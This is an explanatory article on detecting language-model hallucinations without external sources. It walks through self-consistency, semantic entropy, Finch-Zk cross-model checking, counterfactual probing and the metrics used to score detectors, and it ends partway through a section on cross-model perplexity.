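# Detecting AI hallucinations without outside sources: agreement between models and counterfactual tests of confidence

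## What does it mean to detect a hallucination without outside sources?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. The resulting text is almost always fluent, but some of it is false, and the wording rarely shows which parts. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. The obvious way to find them is to check each claim against an encyclopedia, a database or a search engine. A smaller group of methods uses no outside sources and relies only on the answers language models give, how often the models repeat those answers, and how much confidence they assign to them.

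Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. A reader who has never seen the acronym can suspect this without looking it up, because the three answers are unrelated.

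Two papers from August 2025 describe procedures based on such suspicions. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) presents Finch-Zk, an Amazon Web Services system that compares one model's answer with what other models write. *Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Feng, 2025) proposes altering a statement and measuring how the model's confidence changes.

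### Three things that go by one name

Here, a hallucination means a fluent but factually false statement by a language model. Goel and colleagues use roughly this definition, as does Feng, though his also includes claims that are merely unsupported or unverifiable.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead argue in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta, that hallucination and factual error are separate problems. By their definition, a model hallucinates when its output conflicts with its training data (an extrinsic hallucination) or with the text the user supplied (an intrinsic one), whether or not the output is true. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is now false, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. In another example, a user supplies a document stating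 that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model answers Paris. The Games were in fact held there, but the answer counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts both kinds of failure as hallucinations and labels them factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination.

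Hallucinations also differ in whether the model repeats the same error when asked again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "confabulations" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception from its training text also hallucinates in the sense used here, but it gives the same false answer at every attempt.

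The definition of hallucination affects what is needed to detect one. Bang and colleagues point out that judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, whereas consistency with training data or a prompt can in principle be judged without one. A method that looks for factual errors without consulting any documents must therefore infer something about the world from evidence about language models. The quality of that inference depends on how closely model behaviour tracks truth, which has to be measured.

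### Doing without search

This setting is usually called "zero-resource". The term comes from *SelfCheckGPT*, where Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used it for checks that need no external database. They described their method as the first such check for general model answers that works from the text alone. Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025) build on the same method in *SelfCheckAgent* and keep the label. Goel and colleagues prefer "zero-knowledge", and explain in a footnote that they do not mean the cryptographic proofs of that name.

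A zero-resource check, which uses no outside sources, is useful because many questions have no good source to check against. Manakul and colleagues observe that a checker can assess a fact only relative to what its database holds, and a database of encyclopedia articles doesn't cover most of what people ask a chatbot. Goel and colleagues add that for specialised subjects, a comprehensive knowledge base often does not exist, or privacy rules prevent access to it, as with a hospital's records or a company's internal files. Sources also go out of date, and retrieval takes time and money. These problems don't show that a zero-resource check is better than a lookup when a good source is available.

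The "zero" in "zero-resource" means only that a detector uses no outside documents. The checks still take a good deal of computation, because each one has a model generate more text than the user wanted; SelfCheckGPT draws twenty extra answers. Researchers also need to know which statements are true to test whether a detector works. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages about people, then labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found that only 27 percent were accurate.

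### What a checker can see

The evidence available for detecting a hallucination depends on access to the model. A user of a commercial chatbot may see only the text, which makes the model a black box. Some providers also release token probabilities, which Manakul and colleagues call grey-box access. White-box access means the full internal state, the long lists of numbers (activations) that the network computes to produce each token. In practice, it requires a model whose files anyone can download. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, classify token probabilities as white-box access too. If a provider hides the probabilities, a checker can run the same text through an open model and use that model's probabilities instead, but Manakul and colleagues found this clearly worse than using the original ones.

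A checker's access to a model determines which kinds of confidence the checker can obtain. The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100. This can be done with any chatbot, but Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) note in *Verify when Uncertain* that the answer is often inaccurate when the model hasn't been specially trained to report its confidence.

A subtler method, called P(True), is to ask the model whether a statement is true and read the probability of the token for "yes" or "true" instead of the word it answers with. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt lists several answers the model has sampled, then presents one of them with the options "(a) True" and "(b) False". The confidence is the probability of "a". The prompt also included up to twenty solved examples with the correct verdicts, so that version is not quite free of outside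 information. A stated number and P(True) are both forms of verbalized confidence because both require asking the model a question.

The probability of the answer's own words requires no question at all. The model assigned a probability to each token as it wrote, and the probability of the whole answer is their product:

P(answer | question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of a token given the question and the tokens before it. Manakul and colleagues explain why this should carry information. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that has read a great deal about football puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads thinly over many professions, and whatever word comes out is likely to be wrong.

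The product of an answer's token probabilities also depends on things unrelated to truth, such as length and wording. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36, while an answer twice as long with similar token probabilities gives 0.13. Researchers often correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which Farquhar and colleagues say has some empirical success but little theoretical support. Wording is harder to correct for. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" divide the probability among themselves, so a model can look undecided even when all its likely answers name the same city.

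### Ten answers to one question

Asking the model the same question again avoids the wording problem and requires access only to the text. Self-consistency is how closely one model's repeated answers to the same question agree. Suppose a chatbot states that a bridge opened in 1931. The checker asks the question ten more times, with more random sampling. Seven answers give 1931, though their phrasing varies, two give 1932 and one gives 1929.

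SelfCheckGPT scores the original sentence against each sample. In its simplest variant, a language model checks whether each sample supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1, and an unclear reply as 0.5, and the average is the hallucination score. Three of the ten samples don't support the sentence, so its score is 0.3. If the original sentence had given 1929 instead, nine samples wouldn't have supported it and the score would have been 0.9.

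Semantic entropy, the measure of Farquhar and colleagues, scores the question instead of the sentence. A model sorts the ten answers into groups with the same meaning, where two answers share a group if each implies the other. The shares of the groups then go into the standard formula for entropy, which is zero when everything falls into one group and grows as the answers scatter:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

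Ten identical answers would give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones 2.30. The full method weights each group by token probabilities. The version above only counts answers, so it also works on models that don't reveal those probabilities, and it performed about as well. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split a passage into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. The grouping step can make mistakes. When asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The algorithm put these in different groups and raised a false alarm.

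Xue and colleagues attribute the link between scattered answers and falsehood to training. When a model has learned an answer firmly, it assigns that answer nearly all the probability, so resampling repeats it. When it hasn't, training to imitate text still leaves it with a spread of plausible-looking candidates, and resampling produces different ones. For three models and two sets of questions, the researchers also trained a neural network on the pattern of agreement among the samples, using the correct verdicts as labels, to estimate the best score any such method could reach. The best existing methods already scored close to that estimate, so better ways of analyzing the same ten answers would improve detection only slightly.

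Comparing a model's samples can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. If the bridge opened in 1931 and all ten samples give 1932, the SelfCheckGPT score and the semantic entropy are both 0, just as they would be if the answer were right. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method detects arbitrary errors but doesn't protect against systematic ones, such as misconceptions learned from the training text. Some of these confident errors occur even when the model can answer the question correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) picked questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then changed the prompt in harmless ways. Models sometimes gave wrong answers to the changed prompts with high certainty.

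Self-consistency can still help despite the blind spot. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a minimal version on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. On 4,326 factual questions, the share that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong fell from 28 to 9 percent, a large gain for one extra answer and a comparison. The share it got right also fell, from 71 to 61 percent. But the remaining errors had passed the check, so a user would have more reason than before to trust them.

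### Two ways past the blind spot

Cross-model comparison brings in models that may not share the error. If the target model, the one being examined, repeats 1932 and four models from other developers answer 1931, the disagreement reveals an error that resampling missed. Finch-Zk also rewords the question before sending it to the models, since some errors depend on phrasing, and compares the answers sentence by sentence. Xue and colleagues point out that if two models contradict each other, at least one is wrong, while agreement makes an answer more credible. Agreement doesn't prove the answer correct, however, because models learn from overlapping text. If that text says the bridge opened in 1932, the models may all repeat that date.

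Counterfactual probing tests a single model by changing the statement. The checker writes altered versions that are meant to be plausible but incompatible with the original, then measures the model's confidence in each. One of Feng's examples replaces Einstein with Newton in "Einstein developed the theory of relativity." The hope is that a model with real knowledge of the fact will rate the original far above the altered versions, while a model that has made it up will rate them all about the same. Resampling may never reveal this, because a model can answer 1932 ten times in a row and still rate 1931 as nearly as likely when asked about it directly.

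A model may have learned the wrong year, 1932, so thoroughly that it rejects 1931 with full confidence, and the false statement will pass. Each approach therefore depends on an empirical assumption. Comparing models works to the extent that they make different mistakes, and altering statements works to the extent that models reject altered versions of false claims less confidently than altered versions of true ones.

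### Scoring a detector

Researchers test a detector on statements they already know to be true or false. One test can produce several numbers. For example, a detector might be given 100 statements, 20 of them false, and assign each a hallucination score between 0 and 1, here meant as the probability that the statement is false.

| Hallucination score | Statements | False | True | Share actually false |
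|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 3 | 22 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 2 | 48 | 0.04 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.20 |

Suppose the detector flags everything that scores above 0.5. That makes 25 flags, 15 of them deserved.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 15 of 25, or 0.60.
- Recall is the share of false statements that the detector flags: 15 of 20, or 0.75.
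- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. The harmonic mean stays near the lower value, so a detector cannot make up for terrible precision with perfect recall.
- Balanced accuracy averages the recall with the share of true statements that the detector leaves alone, here 70 of 80. The result is 0.81.

Plain accuracy is 0.85, but even a detector that never flagged anything would score 0.80 on this measure, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.50. A weakness of F1 is that it changes with prevalence, the share of tested statements that are false, even if the detector stays the same.

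Expected calibration error measures how far the scores are from the actual rates of false statements. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster. When the forecast is a 70 percent chance of rain, it should rain about 70 percent of the time. In the table, the statements with a score of 0.9 are false 80 percent of the time, a gap of 0.10. The gaps in the other rows are 0.13, 0.18 and 0.06. Weighting each gap by the number of statements in its row gives an expected calibration error of 0.105, where 0 would be perfect. The calculation is the same for a detector that reports confidence in truth instead of suspicion.

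Unlike all of the numbers before calibration, AUROC does not depend on the detector's threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false statement has a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. Counted this way, the false statement scores higher in 1,375 of the table's 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.86, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the signals on this scale. Across six open models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, P(True) 0.70, and entropy computed from the raw wording 0.69. Grouping answers by meaning clearly improved detection.

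Later, broader tests gave less consistent results. Agnimo and colleagues ran 46 measures of uncertainty on three small open models and four tasks, and found none that was reliable across all of them. On short factual questions, the task closest to factual error as defined here, every family of measures did better than guessing. But the ranking of the measures on one task barely predicted their ranking on another. On a task about faithfulness to a supplied document, the best signal for one of the models was answer length, with an AUROC of 0.75. Longer answers contained more unsupported claims. P(True) scored 0.63 there. Among answers of similar length, length was almost useless as a signal.

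## How does comparing several models locate the errors in an answer?

Knowing that an eleven-sentence answer probably contains a mistake is of limited use without knowing where the mistake is. Finch-Zk, a method from Goel and colleagues, tries to identify which sentence is wrong. After other models answer the same question, a judge model checks every sentence of the target model's answer against each new answer. SelfCheckGPT also works sentence by sentence, but Finch-Zk varies both the wording of the question and the model that answers it, and it adds up the judge's labels differently.

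### Rewording the question

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows how an error can depend on phrasing. The researchers repeatedly asked a model whether 3691 is a prime number. It answered no each time, naming 7 and 13 as divisors in one reply and 7 and 19 in another, although 3691 is prime. When they asked whether 3691 can only be divided by 1 and 3691, the same model correctly answered yes.

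Rewording also helped on ordinary factual questions. Zhang and colleagues took 250 questions from HotpotQA, a set whose questions combine several facts, and labelled GPT-3.5's answers by hand. Comparing each answer with ten resampled ones gave an AUROC of 0.74, which rose to 0.81 when they instead compared it with GPT-3.5's answers to ten rewordings of the question, without a second model. The gains shrank after about five rewordings.

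Finch-Zk uses seven versions of each prompt. Three are fixed: the original, the original followed by "Let's think step by step", and the original preceded by a request for at least 1,000 words. A language model, Claude 3 Sonnet by default, writes the other four. One paraphrases the prompt, one puts three sentences of context before it, one adds three sentences at the end, and one breaks it into smaller questions. Requesting a long answer helps with checking details because a longer answer is more likely to mention any given detail.

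A reworded prompt can also introduce errors. If Claude 3 Sonnet wrongly adds, as context, that a bridge opened in 1932, every model that receives this version may repeat the date. Zhang and colleagues had a model compare each rewording with the original question and discarded those that changed the meaning. Goel and colleagues don't describe such a filter.

### Ten samples from four models

Other errors are specific to one model and recur however the prompt is worded. Finch-Zk therefore draws its samples from four models by default: Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The program shuffles the list of models and the list of prompt versions once, then goes through both in order, restarting each list when it runs out. Ten samples therefore use ten different pairings of the 28 possible. Goel and colleagues report that scores varied about 15 percent less between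 runs with this method than when they paired models and prompts at random.

Two of the four samplers are Claude models from Anthropic, which makes the samples less varied. Together these two supply four to six of the ten samples, so a mistake that both make can have half the votes or more. The target model may also be one of the samplers. When Goel and colleagues tested the system on answers by Claude 4 Sonnet, the default list of samplers included that model, so some of the samples only checked whether it agreed with itself when the question was reworded.

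### One sentence against one sample

A program splits the target's answer at sentence boundaries. The judge, by default the small, fast Claude 3 Haiku, then compares each sentence with each sample, so eleven sentences and ten samples require 110 judgements. In an optional mode, the judge handles all the sentences at once for each sample.

The judge's prompt contains the question, the full answer, one sample under the heading "reference", and the sentence to check. The full answer provides context, such as who "he" is in a sentence from the middle of a biography. The judge must reply "no" if the sentence directly contradicts the sample, "neutral" if the sample contains too little on the subject, and "yes" otherwise. Finch-Zk labels these replies "contradiction", "neutral" and "accurate" (meaning only that the sentence fits this one sample), and scores them 1, 0.5 and 0.

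The neutral label corrects a weakness in the yes-or-no question that Manakul and colleagues asked their judge. A biography that omits someone's birthplace doesn't support a sentence about it, so the correct answer is no, and a no counts as fully suspect. True details that few answers mention would then look invented.

### From labels to a verdict

The hallucination score of a sentence is a weighted average over the samples:

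score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where s is the 0, 0.5 or 1 from each judgement and w is its weight. Suppose that there are four samples, of which two contradict the sentence, one supports it and one is silent. With equal weights, the score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.625.

By default, Finch-Zk gives a contradiction weight 4, an accurate label 2, a neutral label 1 and an unknown label 0, so unknown labels drop out. With these weights, the same four judgements give (4 + 4 + 0 + 0.5) / (4 + 4 + 2 + 1) = 0.77. Goel and colleagues call these reliability weights, but the weights depend only on the label, so a contradiction from DeepSeek-R1 counts as much as one from Claude 4 Sonnet, regardless of which model knows more about the subject.

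A sentence is labelled accurate if its score is at most 0.33, a contradiction if it is at least 0.67, and neutral if it falls in between. The sentence in the example is therefore neutral with equal weights and a contradiction with the default ones. Goel and colleagues chose these thresholds by trying out values on the same two datasets for which they report results.

The effect of the weights is easier to see with the usual ten samples:

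| Contradict | Support | Silent | Score, equal weights | Score, Finch-Zk weights | Finch-Zk label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | contradiction |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.667 | neutral |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | accurate |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.75 | contradiction |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.65 | neutral |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neutral |

With equal weights, none of these sentences would reach 0.67. Finch-Zk's weights put an even split just below the threshold and six contradictions against four supporting samples above it. Two contradictions are enough if every other sample neither supports nor contradicts the sentence.

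Finch-Zk labels the whole answer non-factual if any sentence is contradicted, but neutral sentences don't trigger that label. This rule is sensible for a reader who would be misled by one wrong date or dosage, however many true sentences surround it. Finch-Zk also averages the sentence scores into a score for the answer, but the label doesn't depend on that score.

Longer answers are more likely to cause a false alarm, because one flagged sentence is enough to label the whole answer non-factual. Suppose the method wrongly flags 5 percent of true sentences, independently of one another. The probability that it flags no sentence in a fully correct answer of eleven sentences is then 0.95¹¹, or 57 percent, so it labels 43 percent of such answers non-factual. For answers of five sentences, the figure is 23 percent.

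In practice, false alarms are not independent. Goel and colleagues tested detection on FELM, a set of 847 ChatGPT answers in which people had marked the errors. The answers averaged about five segments each. The published figures imply that Finch-Zk wrongly flagged about 13.5 percent of the true sentences but only about 5 percent of the fully correct answers. If false alarms were independent, about half of the correct answers would have been flagged. Most false alarms must therefore have been in answers that also contained a real error, unless the sentence figures also count neutral labels as flags. The 43 percent is better treated as a warning about long answers than as an estimate for Finch-Zk.

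### The Lamport passage

Goel and colleagues illustrate the method with an eleven-sentence passage that a model wrote about the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. The third sentence states that Lamport was born in New York City in 1941 and received a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1972. Finch-Zk flagged only this sentence. The judge model's summary of the conflicts correctly identified Brandeis University as the source of Lamport's doctorate. This correction came from the samples, not from an outside source.

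The passage's average score was only 0.10, which would look reassuring on its own. Several of its eleven sentences, such as the closing one about Lamport's legacy inspiring the next generation, lower the average because they contain almost nothing to check. The passage still counted as non-factual under the one-sentence rule.

The next sentence also passed, although it lists the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) among the places where Lamport worked. Finch-Zk can also rewrite an answer after checking it, and its rewrite gives his employers as SRI International, Digital Equipment Corporation and Microsoft Research. It mentions MIT only as the university where he took his first degree. If the rewrite is right, the check missed an error. The judge's instructions may be the reason, since the judge answers "yes" unless a sample contradicts the sentence or lacks related material, and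 a sample that mentions studying at MIT doesn't directly contradict a sentence about working there.

### Silent samples and mistaken judgements

A sentence scores 0.5 and passes if none of the ten samples supports or contradicts it. This is right for a true but obscure detail, but an invented one can pass the same way. If the target model makes up a minor prize for Lamport, the other models probably won't mention it, and hardly any will write that Lamport never won it. Finch-Zk sends these neutral sentences on for correction, but they can't cause an answer to be classified as non-factual.

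When a judge compares texts written separately, one text often neither supports nor contradicts a fact in the other. *Beyond Questions* (2026) evaluated 20 language models by having a judge compare single facts from their output with reference facts, in both directions. Of the 116,491 facts that the judge did not find supported, it marked most as neutral and a minority as contradictions. For example, one model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and gave its connections, operator and length, but never said that it is a branch line. The judge therefore marked that reference fact as neutral.

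A second model can also miss an error because it declines to answer. Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 questions asking whether a given US state ever had a senator who had attended a given college. The correct answer was always no, and the answer being checked was always yes. Comparing that answer with GPT-3.5's own replies to reworded questions caught 97 percent of the errors. Comparing it with a second model's replies caught 21 percent with Falcon-7b and 46 percent with Guanaco-33b, because both often declined to answer for lack of information. Both had worked well on questions about prime numbers, so a verifier's value depends heavily on whether it will answer questions on the subject being checked.

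The judge's mistakes matter most when few samples bear on a sentence. If all ten samples support a true sentence and the judge misreads one as a contradiction, the score is 0.18 and the sentence is not flagged. If eight samples don't address the sentence and the judge misreads the other two as contradictions, the score is 0.75 and Finch-Zk flags a true statement. Using ten samples reduces the effect of random mistakes, but the same judge model makes every comparison. If Claude 3 Haiku tends to misread some kind of statement, such as a date in an unusual format, it can repeat the mistake on all ten samples. In the tests by Goel and colleagues, replacing the judge changed the results more than changing the number of samples did.

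### Down to the word

Flagging the third sentence of the Lamport passage also casts doubt on the birth year, the birthplace and the subject of the doctorate. A 2025 competition, *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), asked teams to mark errors more precisely. The organizers collected answers from 38 models in 14 languages and chose ones that seemed to contain errors. At least three people compared each answer with Wikipedia and highlighted the fewest characters they would have to change or delete to correct it. Forty-three teams then tried to predict the highlights.

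The organisers compared the characters a system marked with those that most annotators had marked. They used intersection over union, which divides the number of characters in both sets by the number in either. A system can find an error and still score low on this measure. If the annotators highlight "University of California, Berkeley" and a system marks only "Berkeley", the overlap is 8 characters out of 34, or 24 percent. The annotators didn't fully agree on the boundaries either. On a similar measure, their agreement ranged from 49 percent in English to 87 percent in Italian, although English had more annotators, which lowers the figure.

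In *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) of the University of Zurich adapted cross-model comparison to this task without using a judge. They had GPT-4o-mini answer each question 20 times at each of several sampling settings. A program called SimAlign then matched each token of the original answer with a token in each new answer and measured how similar the two were in meaning and context. The team used the median similarity as the token's consistency score and marked tokens below a threshold as hallucinated. They marked a word of several tokens as hallucinated if most of its tokens were. A second version tested self-consistency by taking the new answers from the target model itself.

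This procedure measures how closely the answers resemble each other, whereas Finch-Zk's judge checks whether two statements conflict. A correct word can therefore score badly because the other answers phrase things differently. The team used answers with human highlights to set a separate threshold for each target model, so the method needs some labelled data even though it doesn't look anything up.

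The team compared both versions with two ways of asking GPT-4o-mini directly to find the errors, and with a baseline that marks every character. The figures show the average percentage overlap with the human highlights. The last column covers languages for which the team had no labelled data and used thresholds from elsewhere.

| Method | Ten languages with labelled data | Four languages without |
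|---|---|---|
| Mark everything | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| Self-consistency | 40.9 | 28.1 |
| Consistency with GPT-4o-mini's answers | 46.9 | 41.5 |
| Ask GPT-4o-mini directly | 50.4 | 47.5 |
| Ask it after showing it alternative answers | 51.7 | 49.9 |

Using another model's answers worked clearly better than resampling the target, especially with borrowed thresholds, where self-consistency barely beat marking everything. But that other model, GPT-4o-mini, was presumably stronger than most of the targets, so its knowledge may explain as much of the gain as its independence does. Asking GPT-4o-mini directly to find the errors worked better still. The last method also involves comparison, because GPT-4o-mini first writes five possible answers and then uses them to look for errors. In the first ten languages, those answers added little more than one point to the direct request's score.

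The results behind the averages differ widely between languages. In Finnish, token comparison scored 60 percent against 54 for the better prompt, and in French 57 against 49. Wastl and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini could answer these questions correctly but was worse at locating the errors in another model's answer. In English, the better prompt scored 49 percent and token comparison 42. In Chinese, neither method did meaningfully better than marking everything, which scored 48 percent.

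Other teams in the competition got similar results with different methods. In *Swushroomsia at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Mitrović, Cornelius and colleagues asked several models to highlight the errors themselves, using three prompts, and merged the highlights into a probability of error for each part of the text. In *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025) drew on outside knowledge and reached an average overlap of 53 percent. That is not far above what the Zurich team got by prompting one model, so a lack of sources was probably not the main obstacle to marking errors exactly. Vázquez and colleagues found that even the best systems did no better than chance on the hardest items.

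A second model can also help locate errors without writing anything. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, gave one model's answer to another model to read and recorded the reader's activations at each token. They then trained a classifier on labelled examples to recognise the token where a false passage begins. This requires open weights for the reader but not for the model that wrote the answer. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. On answers by the small model SmolLM2, where guessing would score 0.02, their heaviest classifier scored 0.36 using SmolLM2's own activations and 0.47 using those of the somewhat larger Gemma 2.

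Gemma 2 might have done better because it is the more capable model, so Gupta and Buscaldi also tried the reverse and had SmolLM2 read answers by Mistral, a model about four times its size. The best score from SmolLM2's activations was 0.24, and the best from Mistral's own was 0.22. But Mistral's activations gave the better result with two of the five types of classifier, and the test contained only 57 tokens at which a false passage began.

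## When is a second model worth asking?

A second model is worth using when it reveals errors that comparing the target model's own answers would miss. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They took a model's preferred answer to each question and sampled fifteen more. If the preferred answer was wrong and all sixteen meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on trivia and science questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the small ones, but about as many self-consistent ones, and sometimes slightly more. Resampling can therefore reveal a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

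Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on right answers mixed with only one of the two kinds of error. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail in the last column because the researchers had selected errors where the model gave the same answer every time. The other two rows are more informative because token probabilities and direct questions don't depend on resampling, yet they were also much worse at detecting these errors than others.

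A second model often doesn't share the first model's self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure is weak evidence of how often models share errors in general, because it comes from a single pair and Llama is five times the size of Qwen. But it explains why several research groups have tried to turn disagreement between models into a score.

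### Comparing two sets of answers

Xue and colleagues have the target model and a verifier each answer a question ten times. A small program, trained to recognise when one sentence implies another, compares the answers in pairs and gives each pair an entailment score E between 0 and 1. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the target's answers, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the verifier's, the two measures are:

disagreement within the target = 1 − average of E(aᵢ, aⱼ)

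disagreement between the models = 1 − average of E(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Suppose the target answers 1932 all ten times when asked what year a bridge opened, while the verifier answers 1931 eight times and 1932 twice. If matching years score 1 and different years score 0, disagreement is 0 within the target and 0.8 between the models.

With a perfect verifier, the average entailment between the two sets of answers would be the probability that the target is right. Real verifiers make mistakes, so Xue and colleagues combine the two measures in a weighted average:

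score = (1 − λ) × disagreement within the target + λ × disagreement between the models

where λ is a number between 0 and 1.

The researchers estimated the ceiling for self-consistency with a neural network that received only the target's answers. When they also gave the network the comparisons with a verifier, the estimate rose. On trivia questions, it rose even when the target was Llama 3 70B, the strongest model tested, and the verifier was weaker. With a suitable λ, the weighted average nearly matched the new ceiling. Both ceilings only reflect what one kind of network achieved, so a better method could exceed them.

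Using Llama 3 70B as the verifier was worthwhile, with the largest improvement in AUROC averaging about 0.10 on two sets of questions and 0.07 on a third.

### Separating doubt from disagreement

A target model can look unreliable because its own answers vary or because other models answer differently. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, score these separately. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how similar the lists are. Self-similarity is the average over pairs of the target's own answers. Cross-similarity is the average over pairs of one answer from the target and one from another model. Then:

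within-model uncertainty = 1 − self-similarity

total uncertainty = 1 − cross-similarity

cross-model uncertainty = total − within-model = self-similarity − cross-similarity

The paper calls within-model uncertainty "aleatoric" and cross-model uncertainty "epistemic". Suppose the target nearly always gives the same answer, with a self-similarity of 0.95, but the other models usually give a different one, so that cross-similarity is 0.40. Total uncertainty is then 0.60, of which 0.05 is within-model uncertainty and the remaining 0.55 is cross-model uncertainty. If the target's answers had varied widely, with a self-similarity of 0.40, the total would still be 0.60, but all of it would be within-model uncertainty.

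Self-similarity cancels out of the total, so total uncertainty is the same kind of quantity as Xue's disagreement between the models, but averaged over several verifiers and computed with a different measure of similarity. Splitting the total helps with diagnosis because it distinguishes a target whose own answers vary from one that answers consistently but disagrees with the verifiers.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the scores on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To keep the comparison fair, they computed within-model uncertainty from ten answers by the target, and total uncertainty from two answers by each of the five models, including the target. The table shows AUROC averaged over the five targets for seven of the ten tasks.

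| Task | Within-model uncertainty | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| NQ-open (real search queries) | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 |

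They also tried two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to guessing.

Each task had only 100 questions, so some of these averages rest on very few errors. On CoQA, each model gave three to seven wrong answers. The HotpotQA gain is more reliable because each model made 29 to 42 errors.

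The gains were small where a question has many acceptable answers or many ways to express one, as in TruthfulQA, because two correct models can then appear to disagree. Disagreement also misleads when the target model can answer questions the others can't. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, and total uncertainty scored 0.63 for it, against 0.73 for its own consistency. On NQ-open, its score fell from 0.81 to 0.71. Across the tasks, cross-model uncertainty worked best where the models tended to get the same questions right and worst where they got different ones right.

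### Reading an answer instead of writing one

Both of these methods have the verifier write answers. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) instead have it read the target's answer once. The verifier assigns a probability to every possible token at each position, as it would when writing, and Gorbett and Jana compute two scores from those probabilities.

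Cross-model perplexity measures how improbable the target's words are according to the verifier:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T)

where p is the verifier's probability for each of the T tokens in the answer, given the question and the tokens before it. Cross-model entropy ignores which token the target chose and measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability:

entropy = average over the T positions of −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

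where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

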